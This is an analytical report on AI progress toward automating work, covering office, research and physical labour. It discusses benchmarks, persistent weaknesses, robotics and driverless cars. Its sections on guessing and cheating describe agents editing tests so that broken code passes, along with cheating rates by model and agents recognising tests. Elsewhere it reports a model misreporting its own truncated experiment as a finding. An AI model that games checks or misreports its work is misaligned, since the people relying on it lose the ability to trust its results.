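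Much computer work produces documents instead of images or video, and AI was doing much better at it by February 2026. OpenAI's GDPval has 30 tasks for each of its 44 occupations. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer prepares a quote for a possible client. In another, a supervisor at a private investigation firm writes up an insurance claim from two field reports. Experts compare the AI's result with a professional's and pick the better one or declare a tie.

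Brand and Burnham report that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro won 60% of these comparisons and tied 14%. The model had already overtaken the professionals, since graders preferred its work more than twice as often as they preferred theirs. The usual headline figure adds wins and ties, which gives 74%. Matching the professionals would take a score of 57%, because two equally good professionals who tied 14% of the time would each win 43%.

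Even so, the remaining 26% could include both reports that are slightly worse than the expert's and reports with a ruinous mistake, a difference that matters a lot to an employer. Brand and Burnham also point out that nobody has shown whether the graders think like paying customers or are swayed by appearance. About 5% of the tasks have also become easier since experts wrote them, because they cover a period that was then in the future, such as the first half of 2025 in the energy market, and a model can now look up what happened.

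The comparison between equals also suggests that a perfect score on the Remote Labor Index is unrealistic, because a second competent freelancer would sometimes produce worse work than the first. Testers could measure how often this happens by having other freelancers repeat some of the projects. Until they do, the automation rate probably understates how close AI is to an ordinary professional.

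Mercor's APEX-Agents covers more specialised work. One task asks whether the data exposed in a security breach counts as personal data under European law, and the agent has to find the relevant files, which are mixed in with an unrelated client's. An AI grader checks the answer against a list of specific facts. Checking facts is much easier than judging an animation, so the failure of the Remote Labor Index's AI judge is not a strong reason to distrust these scores.

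The best model in February, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 30% on APEX-Agents, but it could probably have done better. The scaffold made agents manage 79 tools, many of which only repackaged programming tools the models already knew how to use. Brand and Burnham suspect a simpler coding tool would have given better results.

### Tasks nobody mentioned

Brand and Burnham think that even near-perfect scores would not mean AI had automated whole professions, because the tasks are too self-contained. They expect an effect like the one coding agents have had on programmers, who now write less code themselves and spend more time planning, delegating and checking.

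Self-contained tasks don't test whether an agent warns clients about risks they didn't ask about. *DAYJOB* (2026), a test from Surge AI, which sells training data to AI developers, includes a client called Anna who moved out of her flat in August 2024. She asks whether it would be better for tax to sell in October 2026 or January 2027. An agent correctly answered that either date would let her exclude up to $250,000 of her gain from tax. But the exclusion requires her to have lived there for two of the five years before the sale, so she would lose it if the sale fell through and she waited until after August 2027. The agent didn't warn her about this, but it would have passed a test that scored only the question she asked.

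Brand and Burnham's argument applies less to freelancers than to employees. A freelancer who sells floor plans receives a brief and some files and sends back a finished product. Freelancers also have to find clients and work out what those clients want, and the Remote Labor Index leaves out projects that need direct contact with the client. But producing the work is a large part of what freelancers are paid for, so a score of 41.3% comes much closer to measuring their jobs than an office manager's.

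### Regular work at a research organisation

Epoch AI has tested AI models on its own work, and these tests include some of what the other tests leave out. Six models attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres, and research design (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much background as a new employee, and one attempt at each task with no human help.

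Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra achieved October's top score by meeting 65% of the requirements, but neither produced an acceptable result. Hong and colleagues found that the models did better at clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis. The models could suggest promising research directions, but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could run. When Fable 5.1 was asked for a graphic in Epoch AI's style, with many examples to learn from, it crammed in so much information that the graphic was hard to read, while a human designer produced a clean, simple chart.

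Hong retested with the newest models in November and reached the same conclusion. That month, Fable 5.2 could complete two fifths of a set of freelance projects but fell short at a small research organisation.

Epoch AI's result is weaker evidence than it looks, because it covers only 11 tasks. Even if they were a random sample of the organisation's work, failing all of them would be consistent with AI being able to do up to about 24% of that work. They weren't a random sample, though, since Epoch AI had removed the chart-making task that AI could already do. The test also required AI to produce finished work on its first attempt without asking questions, which new employees don't have to do.

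### Ethan Mollick's trials

Feedback made a large difference when Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, tried Fable 5.2 before its release. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026), he defines AGI as AI that matches most human experts at most intellectual tasks people can do with a computer, which he admits leaves out most jobs. He calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI", because it is still much worse than people at important parts of many tasks.

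One of his requests was to turn a tiny keyboard with light-up keys into a games console. As far as he could tell, no public instructions for this existed. Fable read the code of the two programs that control the keyboard, worked out how to use its lights, knob and joystick, and wrote six playable games at the first attempt.

Mollick also asked Fable to launch a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. Fable considered 22 ideas and chose a newsletter telling equipment salespeople which park and water projects local governments were planning. It read the public agendas of 201 local governments to write the first issues. Mollick would have been impressed if a team of his MBA students had produced the plan. But he stopped before launch, partly because he worried that the business would take customers' money and give them poor service.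 The trial therefore shows that Fable can plan a business, but it didn't test whether Fable can run one.

In one trial, Fable built a website recreating a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The site covered all 35 major works on the reading list and annotated poems with Auden's own published comments. Mollick thinks this would have taken people months, and he found no major errors. The first version was accurate but joyless, the next was a childish game, and some explanations of the poems ignored what Auden had said about them. Fable fixed each problem within minutes after it was pointed out, but didn't find any of them itself.

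A few minutes of criticism from an expert turned the first version of the Auden site into something that would otherwise have taken months. A test that allowed no human help would count that first version as a failure. In February, Anson Ho had given Claude about forty comments on an article and still wanted to start again. The tasks were different, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that AI's failures may be getting easier to fix. A pass rate doesn't measure this kind of progress, because the work still needs a person's help.

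Mollick chose his own tasks and judged most of the results himself, so we can't use his trials to estimate how often Fable succeeds. They do show that some of its work is far more ambitious than anything in GDPval.

### From test scores to a share of work

Both the scores and the ranking of models vary between tests. On the Remote Labor Index, Fable 5 completed two and a half times as many projects as GPT-5.5. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that GPT-5.5 was slightly ahead on Agents' Last Exam, another test covering several fields, with 24% to Fable 5's 22%. Fable 5's safety filters passed some questions to a weaker model, but Fable 5 did no better than GPT-5.5 even on the questions it answered itself. So a model's lead on one kind of work may not carry over to another, and nobody can combine the scores as if they all measured one general ability to work.

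| Test | Best result | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | 41.3% (November 2026) | AI can complete about two fifths of a set of self-contained freelance projects, many of them visual or audio |
| GDPval | 74% (February 2026) | Experts prefer AI's work to a professional's on most clearly specified office documents |
| APEX-Agents | 30% (February 2026) | AI can complete a sizeable minority of tasks in three professions that Mercor made deliberately hard |
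| Epoch AI's own tasks | No task at employee standard (October 2026) | AI can't yet take over most of one research organisation's harder tasks unaided |
| Mollick's trials | No rate | AI can produce some work that would take experts months |

None of these results is an estimate for all paid computer work. The Remote Labor Index covers 23 of Upwork's 64 fields. Its projects, like the tasks in GDPval and APEX-Agents, involve no conversation with a client or colleague.

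As a rough calculation, suppose that self-contained tasks take up half of the hours people are paid to work at a computer, and that AI can complete between 40% and 75% of those tasks but almost none of the rest without help. AI would then cover between 20% and 37% of the hours. If self-contained tasks take up only 30% of the hours, the range is 12% to 22%, and if they take up 70%, it is 28% to 52%. These shares of self-contained work are guesses, but they affect the answer about as much as the disagreement between the tests does. Researchers could narrow the range by recording how much working time people spend on tasks they could hand over with a written brief.

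## Which weaknesses of AI persist, and why?

In September 2025, *Understanding AI Trajectories*, by Heitmann, Hinrichsen and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), examined what kept AI from automating most cognitive labour. It drew on a literature review, expert interviews and a workshop. It concluded that AI fell short on certain types of task and in reliability, adaptability and original insight, and it proposed eight indicators of progress. AISI's summary describes six limitations, which are a useful baseline because AI has had more than a year to overcome them.

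| Limitation in 2025 | Evidence at the time | Evidence in late 2026 | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original insight | AI-written papers mostly recycled ideas | AI has settled famous open problems | Gone in mathematics, persists in choosing questions |
| Long tasks | People were ahead on tasks of more than a few hours | Horizons of up to 27 hours on checkable tasks | Shrinking fast |
| Reliability | Confident errors | Large differences between developers | Shrinking unevenly |
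| Hard-to-verify tasks | AI lagged outside fields like maths and coding | METR staff found no AI-designed evaluation useful | Persists, but shrinking |
| Complex environments | A shop run by Claude made no profit | Better results with strict procedures, but few recent trials | Probably shrinking |
| Adaptability | No natural way to keep learning after release | Models still depend mainly on notes and supplied documents | Persists |

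The list is biased because AISI mostly interviewed experts who think that scaling up language models could be enough to produce AGI. Someone like Yann LeCun, who disagrees, would probably have added the lack of a model of the physical world. The list is therefore more useful for tracking weaknesses that current methods might fix than for finding one that they can't.

### Original insight

Most experts AISI interviewed considered AI's failure to produce original insights of scientific value a major shortcoming. Since then, mathematicians have used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and AI has settled many other well-known problems. A model can't copy a proof that nobody has found, so AI no longer has this weakness in mathematics.

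But people had chosen those problems long before, and proofs can be checked. AI can now have original ideas when there is a clear test of whether they work. The remaining limitation is mostly one of judgement, because AI is much less dependable at deciding which ideas are worth testing. Epoch AI's staff found that models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments, and at OpenAI people still judge which ideas and results to pursue.

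### Why small errors don't simply add up

A common argument that AI can't do long tasks uses one line of arithmetic. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and a task has 100 steps, it gets all of them right with probability

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

With 500 steps, the probability is below 1%. LeCun has used a version of this argument against models that write one word at a time, and AISI also warns that small errors can compound over many steps.

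The calculation assumes that every error is permanent and ruins the result. People also make more than one mistake in 100 steps, but they notice most of them. If the agent catches and fixes nine out of ten of its errors, only 0.1% of steps leave a lasting error. The probability of success is then 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%, even though the agent makes errors just as often as before. A coding agent's errors are often easy to notice, because a faulty program tends to crash or fail a test.

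METR's measurements show how much the rate of unrepaired errors can fall. A model with a one-hour time horizon succeeds at half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour. If we count each minute of the person's work as one step, that model makes an error it doesn't repair in about 1.2% of steps. At the 27-hour horizon that Kinniment and colleagues report, the rate is about 0.04%, or one step in 2,300. Models have become either much more accurate or much better at repairing their mistakes, and probably both.

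The arithmetic also leads to a wrong prediction. If failures came from random slips that were equally likely at every step, the chance of success would halve each time a task got longer by one 50% horizon, and the 80% horizon would be about a third as long as the 50% horizon (log₂ 1.25 ≈ 0.32). OpenAI's data on its own research tasks allow a rough test. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives success rates without human help for two task lengths. The horizons below come from fitting METR's curve to those rates, taking 2.8 and 5.7 hours as typical lengths.

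| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

In October the 80% horizon was about an eighth of the 50% horizon. Agents failed at some quite short tasks while finishing many long ones, so a task's content must matter a great deal, not only its number of steps. The Remote Labor Index supports this, since success there didn't fall as projects got longer.

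These figures may also explain why Naam and METR see such different trends. The 50% horizon at OpenAI grew 2.6 times in seven months, doubling about every five months, which is fairly close to METR's pace. The 80% horizon, which Naam uses, hardly grew. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Naam's own adjusted estimate for OpenAI is also 16 minutes. Agents seem to have learned to do many more long tasks while still failing at a minority of short ones.

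The 80% figures are uncertain, though. They come from extending the curve to tasks much shorter than the data cover, and rounding in the published percentages could move each figure by about four minutes. The tasks may also have become harder, since OpenAI reported in September that its agents were handling increasingly complex work. An employee who sees an agent succeed at easy jobs will give it harder ones, which can hide an improvement in reliability.

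### Judgement without quick feedback

In November METR expanded its tests to include tasks that no program can score. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers rated the designs. Newsroom America reports that METR staff considered none of the designs useful. Yet METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this task, while models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar".

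Both results can be true if a design can be competent without being worth running, just as a journal editor rejects many papers that contain no mistakes. This fits Faisal's description of the designs as not good enough for METR to use. By either account, models improved a lot in a year and still didn't produce anything METR wanted. News reports give no figure for how many human proposals would pass the same test. If METR's researchers also discard most of their own ideas, the score of zero is weaker evidence against the models than it seems.

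In the other task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. This comparison makes the result a better sign of a real gap, although doing well depends on agreeing with whoever set the standard, and philosophers often disagree.

Earlier tests had found similar problems. METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before the model's release in June. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model had solved in METR's tests, but it occasionally misread nuanced instructions. On a more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success and which information to prioritise. METR concluded that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. METR's September assessment of Mythos 5.1 included an open-ended research task, a test of conceptual reasoning and a competition to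 train a small language model quickly (METR, 2026).

The most likely cause is the lack of a good training signal. Reinforcement learning on code can use millions of attempts, each with a clear result within minutes. If a developer trained a model to choose research directions in the same way, each attempt might take months and a lot of computing, and the result would still be hard to interpret, because a good idea can fail through bad luck or poor execution. AISI makes the same point about strategic decisions, whose consequences are slow to appear and hard to trace to any one action. Some decisions also depend on taste, so two competent judges may give opposite scores.

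Epoch AI found a recent speed-up in programming and mathematics, which fits this explanation. But checkability can't explain why OpenAI's agents usually fail at writing code to run finished models, since such code is easier to check than most work. Perhaps the code depends on details of OpenAI's own hardware and software, which a model can't learn from public examples.

Developers have several ways around a missing training signal. They can pay experts to compare pieces of work, which is slow, or train the model to predict how past decisions turned out. They can also use an AI judge, but a model trained on the judge's ratings will learn its errors as well as its sound judgements. Skill in work that can be checked may also carry over to other work. The improvement on METR's design task suggests that some of this is working, but nobody can draw a reliable trend from so few tasks. Matt Putz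 of METR expects this to stay difficult, because work that depends on judgement is hard to quantify.

### Checking its own work

Error correction only helps if the agent detects the error. An agent can usually detect a slip, because the result differs from its plan. It is much less likely to detect a misunderstanding, because the plan itself is wrong and the result matches it. For example, an agent that misreads a brief for a two-bedroom flat can draw three bedrooms, check the drawing against its plan, and find nothing wrong.

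This explains some of the failures in the previous two sections. GPT-6 Astra cut off its own test subjects and then reported their missing answers as a finding. Fable 5.2 made an accurate but joyless website about Auden's course and improved it within minutes when Ethan Mollick told it what was wrong. Fable evidently could make the better version but lacked the judgement to see that the first one wasn't good enough.

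Models would be more useful if they checked their own work better, even if they got no better at the work itself. Suppose an agent does 100 projects and 40 of the results are good. If it approves 38 of the good ones and 30 of the 60 bad ones, the client receives 68 results, of which only 56% are good, and still has to inspect everything. If it approves the same 38 good ones but only six bad ones, the client receives 44 results, of which 86% are good, and for many purposes could stop inspecting most of them.

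A second agent can catch some errors, as the critic in the Remote Labor Index did. But a critic that is a copy of the same model may share the original agent's misunderstanding. People have this problem too, so architectural practices ask someone from outside the project to review important drawings.

The training signal is again part of the cause. Training that rewards only a correct final answer teaches a model to assess its own work accurately only where this helps it get the answer right. Developers could reward accurate self-assessment directly by asking the model to predict whether its work will pass and scoring the prediction. This works well for tasks whose results can be checked, but for a task like making a website about poetry, the developer first needs a reliable way to judge such websites.

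### Pictures and graphical software

Much software has no convenient text interface. An agent typically uses such a program by looking at a screenshot, choosing where to click or what to type, and then looking at a new screenshot. This is slow, and a small misreading can put a window in the wrong wall of a building design. It also works badly when the screen changes faster than the model can respond, which is one reason agents couldn't playtest real-time games for the Remote Labor Index.

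Rising scores on the Remote Labor Index, which includes many visual projects, suggest that this weakness is shrinking quickly. Agents can also often avoid using the screen. Professional 3D programs often accept scripts, so an agent can model a building in code and open the image only to check it.

Checking the work is then the harder part. It's easy to test whether a door is 90 centimetres wide, and developers can train models on thousands of such questions, but whether a chart is easy to read is a matter of judgement. Fable 5.1 had no trouble with the software when it made a graphic for Epoch AI, but it crowded in too much information. So some apparent weaknesses in seeing are really part of the weakness in judgement, which better mouse control won't fix.

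### Learning on the job

A new employee gets better at the job for years, but a language model's parameters normally stay fixed after release. During a task, the model can use what is in its context window, the text and images it can process at once, but it loses that information when the next task starts with an empty window. Some of the experts AISI interviewed thought that AGI would be impossible without continual learning, which means lasting improvement from experience after release.

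Developers mostly work around the problem with larger context windows and with software scaffolds that keep notes. A window of a million tokens (the word fragments that models process) holds about 750,000 words of English. If an employee reads and hears 20,000 words in a working day, that is less than two months of work. Notes can cover a longer period because most of those words are not worth keeping. An agent that writes down a client's budget and dislikes will still have that information next year, probably more reliably than a person would.

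Notes work less well for skills than for facts. An agent that can learn only by writing notes to itself faces Polanyi's paradox again, as AI built on hand-written rules did. It can record that the senior partner rejected a façade, but it may be unable to write down what a junior architect would gradually absorb from fifty such rejections. Epoch AI gave models many examples of its graphics, but they still didn't produce a good one. The usual tests, such as LoCoMo and LongMemEval, which AISI lists, miss this distinction because they mainly test whether a model can recall facts from long conversations.

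The more direct solution is to keep changing the parameters. AISI mentions Self-Adapting Language Models, a research method in which a model writes its own training examples from new information and then trains on them. There are several obstacles to doing this for every customer:

- Training on new material can damage older abilities, a problem that researchers call catastrophic forgetting.
- Each customer would need a separate version of the model, which costs more to run than one version shared by everyone.
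- A model that keeps changing may stop being the model whose safety the developer tested.
- A single experience provides little to learn from, and the model may draw the wrong lesson.

Only the first and last of these are clearly technical limits. A developer could accept the extra cost and risk if customers would pay enough. Although each model doesn't learn, the AI industry does, because developers release a new model every few months and can use what researchers have found out about the old one's failures. That helps with weaknesses common to many workplaces, but a model won't learn how one particular practice likes its drawings unless the practice hands over its records for training.

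How much AI's inability to learn continually matters depends on the job. A translator of instruction manuals may need little more than a glossary, while a manager's value comes largely from having known colleagues for years. Of the weaknesses on AISI's list, this one shows the least sign of being solved, but better notes and larger context windows could make it unimportant for a lot of work before anyone solves it.

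### Running a shop

In Project Vend, a 2025 trial of whether AI could manage a small business, Anthropic let a Claude model run a shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. Claude had a fridge of snacks, a budget and the power to set prices. By Anthropic's account, when a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15, Claude said only that it would bear the offer in mind. It also sold metal cubes for less than it had paid and gave discounts to almost anyone who asked. AISI cites the shop's failure to make a profit as a sign that AI struggles in messy environments. It also cites AI Village, where teams of agents take on projects such as raising money for charity.

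Newer models did better in a second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025. They had software for tracking stock and customers and had to follow procedures such as looking up prices and delivery times before making an offer. Weeks with a loss became rare. But when reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* tried a similar machine in their newsroom that month, they talked it into giving its stock away.

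Both trials are about a year old, so they are weak evidence of how well Fable 5.2 could run a shop. Mollick's trial is more recent, but he stopped it before the business opened. Few researchers run such experiments, because they take months and the model is out of date by the end.

The shop trials are still useful for finding the causes of mistakes. Anthropic suspected that Claude gave so many discounts because its training as a helpful assistant had made it too accommodating, and developers can change that training. Procedures fixed other mistakes without any change to the model, as they do for inexperienced staff. Profit is also an easily understood measure of how well a shop is run, so developers could train models in simulated shops. Such training would help less with customers who invent new ways to cheat, since real people are more inventive than the simulation's designer. Dealing with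 these customers takes judgement and the ability to remember earlier tricks.

### Guessing and cheating

A model that doesn't know an answer can admit this or guess. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often models guess on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of questions on which a model guessed, out of those it didn't answer correctly. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) reports a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. The other rates here come from the firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026).

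| Model | Setting | Guessed when it couldn't answer correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum effort | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum effort | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High effort | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | High effort not stated | 4% |

If each of these models failed to answer 400 questions correctly, GPT-6.2 Astra would give 236 wrong answers and Gemini 4 Argon would give 16. The rate doesn't measure a model's knowledge, since a model that refused every question would score a perfect 0%, so an employer also needs to know how many questions each model gets right.

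Models guess partly because of how developers score them. Suppose a correct answer earns one point, an admission of ignorance earns nothing, and a wrong answer costs k points. A model that is right with probability p gains on average by guessing if

p > k / (1 + k)

Many tests set k, the penalty for a wrong answer, at zero, so any guess that might be right is worth making. If k is 1, the model should guess only when it is more than 50% sure, and if k is 3, only when it is more than 75% sure. AISI similarly suggests that training which rewards confident claims may cause some hallucinations. If so, those hallucinations don't reveal a limit on what models can do. A developer who wants fewer guesses can raise the penalty, but the model will then withhold some correct answers it wasn't sure about.

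Cheating is a more serious fault, because it defeats checking. A coding agent cheats if, for example, it edits a test so that its broken program passes. The security company Gray Swan measured how often agents cheated across 25 scenarios in *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026):

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
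| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, the kind of training that made AI so good at programming, can by itself teach AI to cheat. If an agent finds a way to pass the test without doing the work, training strengthens that behaviour too, unless the developer finds and closes the loophole.

Such large differences between models of about the same age suggest that neither guessing nor cheating is a fixed property of language models. Gemini 4 Argon's guessing rate of 4% shows that guessing is avoidable. Cheating can vary widely even within one company, since Google made both the model that cheated in 8% of runs and the one that cheated in 63%. An employer who cares about either fault can choose a better model today, and other developers have an example to copy.

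No model in these results is clearly best at both honesty about facts and honesty about work. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least but guessed most, so developers seem to need to address the two separately. Low cheating rates may also make a model look more honest than it is, because agents sometimes recognise that they are in a test, and a developer can train against familiar forms of cheating without removing the tendency to find new ones. Even at a rate of 0.8%, a company that runs a million tasks a month would have 8,000 cases of cheating to find each month.

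### Sorting the weaknesses by cause

Comparing models from different developers helps to sort the remaining weaknesses by cause. If one leading model mostly avoids a fault that another has, developers' choices probably explain much of it. If all models are weak at a kind of work but strong at similar work that can be checked quickly, they probably lack a training signal for the first kind. Other weaknesses follow from the design of the models, such as those that arise because parameters don't change after release.

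| Weakness | Main cause | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| Judgement without quick feedback | No good training signal | Some checkable code is also difficult for AI |
| Checking its own work | No good training signal | Developers also choose how much checking to pay for |
| Visual work and graphical software | No good training signal for visual quality | Slow responses are partly a limit of the design |
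| Continual learning | Limit of the design | Cost and safety also discourage developers |
| Open-ended projects | No good training signal | Forgetting and eagerness to please make it worse |
| Guessing | Developer's choice | Fewer guesses can mean fewer correct answers |
| Cheating | Developer's choice | Flawed training signals create the temptation |

The sorting is rough, but it shows that the weaknesses are not independent. A reliable way to judge work that no program can check would help with four of the seven, because developers could use it as a training signal and agents could use it to check their own work. Counting the items on a list like AISI's may therefore overestimate how many separate discoveries AI still needs. But this method of judging may also be harder to find than people who count the items expect, since a judge good enough to train AI to be an excellent architect would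 need to know most of what excellent architecture requires.

The causes also need different remedies. Developers can reduce guessing in their next model if customers demand it. More spending on expert graders, simulated workplaces and computing can gradually improve training signals. Continual learning may need a new method, and new methods don't arrive at a steady rate. Heitmann and colleagues found that more computing had driven much of the progress up to 2025, but they were unsure how much of the remaining progress would need fundamental research. If much of it does, AI's growing share of research work matters more than any trend in test scores, and AI is still bad at choosing what to research.

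## How far is AI from doing physical work?

AISI's list covers what AI lacks for cognitive labour, so it leaves out the largest gap, which is physical work. In *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?*, Dingel and Neiman (2020) sorted American occupations by whether they could be done entirely from home. They found that 37% of jobs could be, and that these jobs paid 46% of all wages. So even if AI could do all of these jobs, it would cover less than half of American work, whether measured by jobs or by wages. The share of jobs that can be done from home is smaller in poorer countries.

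The estimate is from 2020, but the pandemic probably changed where people work more than it changed which tasks are physical. According to Chicago Booth's *Does Hybrid Work, Work?*, Dingel and Neiman regard 37% as an upper bound. But they classify a job as impossible to do from home if any essential part of it must be done on site. A nurse spends some of her shift writing notes, so the share of working hours that require physical presence may well be below 63%.

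By the rough estimate above, AI can do 20% to 37% of the work people do at a computer, measured in hours. If computer work takes up 37% of all working hours, AI can do only about 7% to 14% of all work, not counting work done by robots.

### Moravec's paradox

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it is fairly easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's perception and mobility. This became known as Moravec's paradox. AI has since solved mathematical problems that had defeated people for decades. But Rivière and Denain's *Where Autonomy Works* (2026), a review for Epoch AI, reports that as of February 2026 no general-purpose robot had made a salad.

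Moravec's explanation was that natural selection has refined seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is recent. People therefore barely notice how complicated it is to pick up a cup. But today's robots learn from examples instead of hand-written rules, and the more pressing problem is a shortage of examples.

Developers of language models could start from a huge body of existing text, but robot developers have no similar record of physical skills, such as how hard to grip a wet plate. GESDA, a Geneva foundation that tracks emerging science, considers data a bigger barrier for robots than touch sensors or batteries, because it is much harder to collect. Usually a person has to steer a robot through a task many times, or the robot has to practise in real time. The company Physical Intelligence used data from around 104 homes to train one model that tidies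 bedrooms.

Physical mistakes are also harder to undo. Software agents can finish long tasks despite frequent mistakes because they can correct them, for example by rerunning a failed program. A robot can't undo breaking a plate or overcooking pasta, so it benefits much less from error correction.

Robots need the most precision when they touch things. A robot can be 10 centimetres off course while crossing a room, but not while grasping a glass. Rivière and Denain accordingly find that robots are much better at getting around than at handling objects. The Elios 3, a $29,000 drone, can already inspect boilers, mine shafts and other enclosed spaces by itself and record 3D scans. AI may therefore learn to inspect buildings well before it can construct them, which could bring forward the automation of an architect's site visits.

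### Demonstrations and trials

Rivière and Denain sorted 14 tasks by how far the best robot had got:

| Stage in February 2026 | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Full commercial use | Picking varied items in a warehouse; underwater inspection |
| Pilots | Moving a person through a large building; delivering food |
| Works in the lab | Sorting packages; folding laundry; tidying a bedroom |
| Serious limits in the lab | Connecting cables inside a computer; inserting small objects; watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the rubbish |
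| Early research | Assembling flat-pack furniture; cooking simple meals |

Company videos can make robots look more capable than they are. Tesla's Optimus dropped a rubbish bag into an outdoor bin, but it was in a training warehouse and hadn't taken the bag out of an indoor bin or closed the bag. When a Berkeley robot assembled a simple shelf, it only positioned the planks, and a person drove all the screws. 1X's household robot, Neo, has watered plants on film, but apparently not on its own.

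Long, uncut runs are better evidence. A DYNA Robotics robot folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours without human intervention, with a 99.4% success rate. The company's robots then folded over 200,000 towels for commercial clients in three months, and 99% of the towels were good enough. But these are the company's own figures, and towels vary little. Physical Intelligence reports 95% success on T-shirts and shorts, 75% on harder items such as jeans, and about 52% on a set of difficult tasks that included unlocking a door with a key.

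Warehouse robots succeed over 99% of the time, partly because the owner can arrange the building around them. Even there, Amazon's Vulcan robot alerts a person when it can't handle an item. Loki Robotics has run cleaning robots in offices and on campuses for eight-hour shifts, but people had to take over remotely in many unusual cases.

Homes are harder because each one is different and people keep moving things around. Physical Intelligence has some of the best results in unfamiliar homes. The company reports that one of its models folded 50 new items in a new home and that another tidied bedrooms it had never seen, though the second model often failed at the first attempt. The Robot Report (2026) notes that the industry has struggled to get any robots except vacuum cleaners into people's homes.

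Two trials from September 2026 give more precise figures for unfamiliar conditions. *WLA³* (2026) tested robot-control models on six tasks after moving the objects and changing the lighting and background. The paper's own model succeeded 81.9% of the time, compared with 66.2% for Physical Intelligence's π0.5. But both models had already trained on demonstrations of those six tasks, so the result is a poor guide to how either would do on a new one.

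*Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) used a model that estimates the chance of success to score a robot's practice attempts. Developers lack this sort of training signal for much office work. After practice, the robot picked a carrot off a moving conveyor in 42 of 50 trials, up from 32. It succeeded in all 25 trials under familiar conditions but in only 17 of the 25 under unfamiliar ones, such as a carrot near the edge of the robot's reach.

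Many published tests are smaller still. According to *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026), researchers usually run fewer than 15 trials at a time. A robot that succeeds in all 15 trials could still have a true failure rate of about 18% (0.82¹⁵ ≈ 0.05), which is far too high for a hospital.

### Driverless cars

Companies have tried harder to automate driving than any other physical job. In 2012 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would be able to experience self-driving cars within five years. In 2019 Elon Musk expected over a million Tesla robotaxis on the road the following year. General Motors planned for its subsidiary Cruise to launch a robotaxi service in 2019, but stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi work in 2024. Google's project, now called Waymo, opened a driverless service to the public in part of the Phoenix area in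 2020.

By September 2026 Waymo was operating in 14 American cities (Compton, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, 2026). Bloomberg's estimates add up to at least 3,600 cars, more than half of them in San Francisco and Los Angeles (cited in Der letzte Führerscheinneuling, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, 2026). In October Waymo added nearly 250 square miles to its service in five areas (Lambert, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*, 2026).

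Waymo's driverless cars have a good safety record. The company has analysed over 270 million driverless miles in five areas, up to June 2026. It estimates that its cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer with serious injuries. The 95% reduction amounts to 55 fewer crashes by Waymo's count, or about three instead of 58.

An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers, though the gap was smaller. Waymo had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile over about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). In Austin, however, Waymo's crash rate was higher than that of human drivers.

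It is too early to compare Waymo's death rate with that of human drivers. There are roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles driven on American roads, so average drivers would have had only about three in the distance Waymo analysed. Quartz (2026) also reports that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance.

Waymo's driverless cars still face several restrictions. The company stopped using freeways for more than two months this year and resumed at the end of July. In August it was still preparing to test driverless cars on freeways in Dallas, which Waymo's *From the road* (2026) describes as the last step before offering those routes to riders.

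Waymo's robotaxis in California have eliminated most of the driving labour, rather than just moving it to remote control centres, as critics suspect. The state's data allow a rough check. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that remote staff helped Waymo's cars there 161,824 times between July and September, about four times per 100 rides. If each case took five minutes, that would be about 13,500 hours for 4.08 million rides, or the working time of 27 full-time staff. Waymo needs more people than that, because some must wait for calls and others clean, charge and repair the cars. The cars also drove 47.9% of their miles without a passenger.

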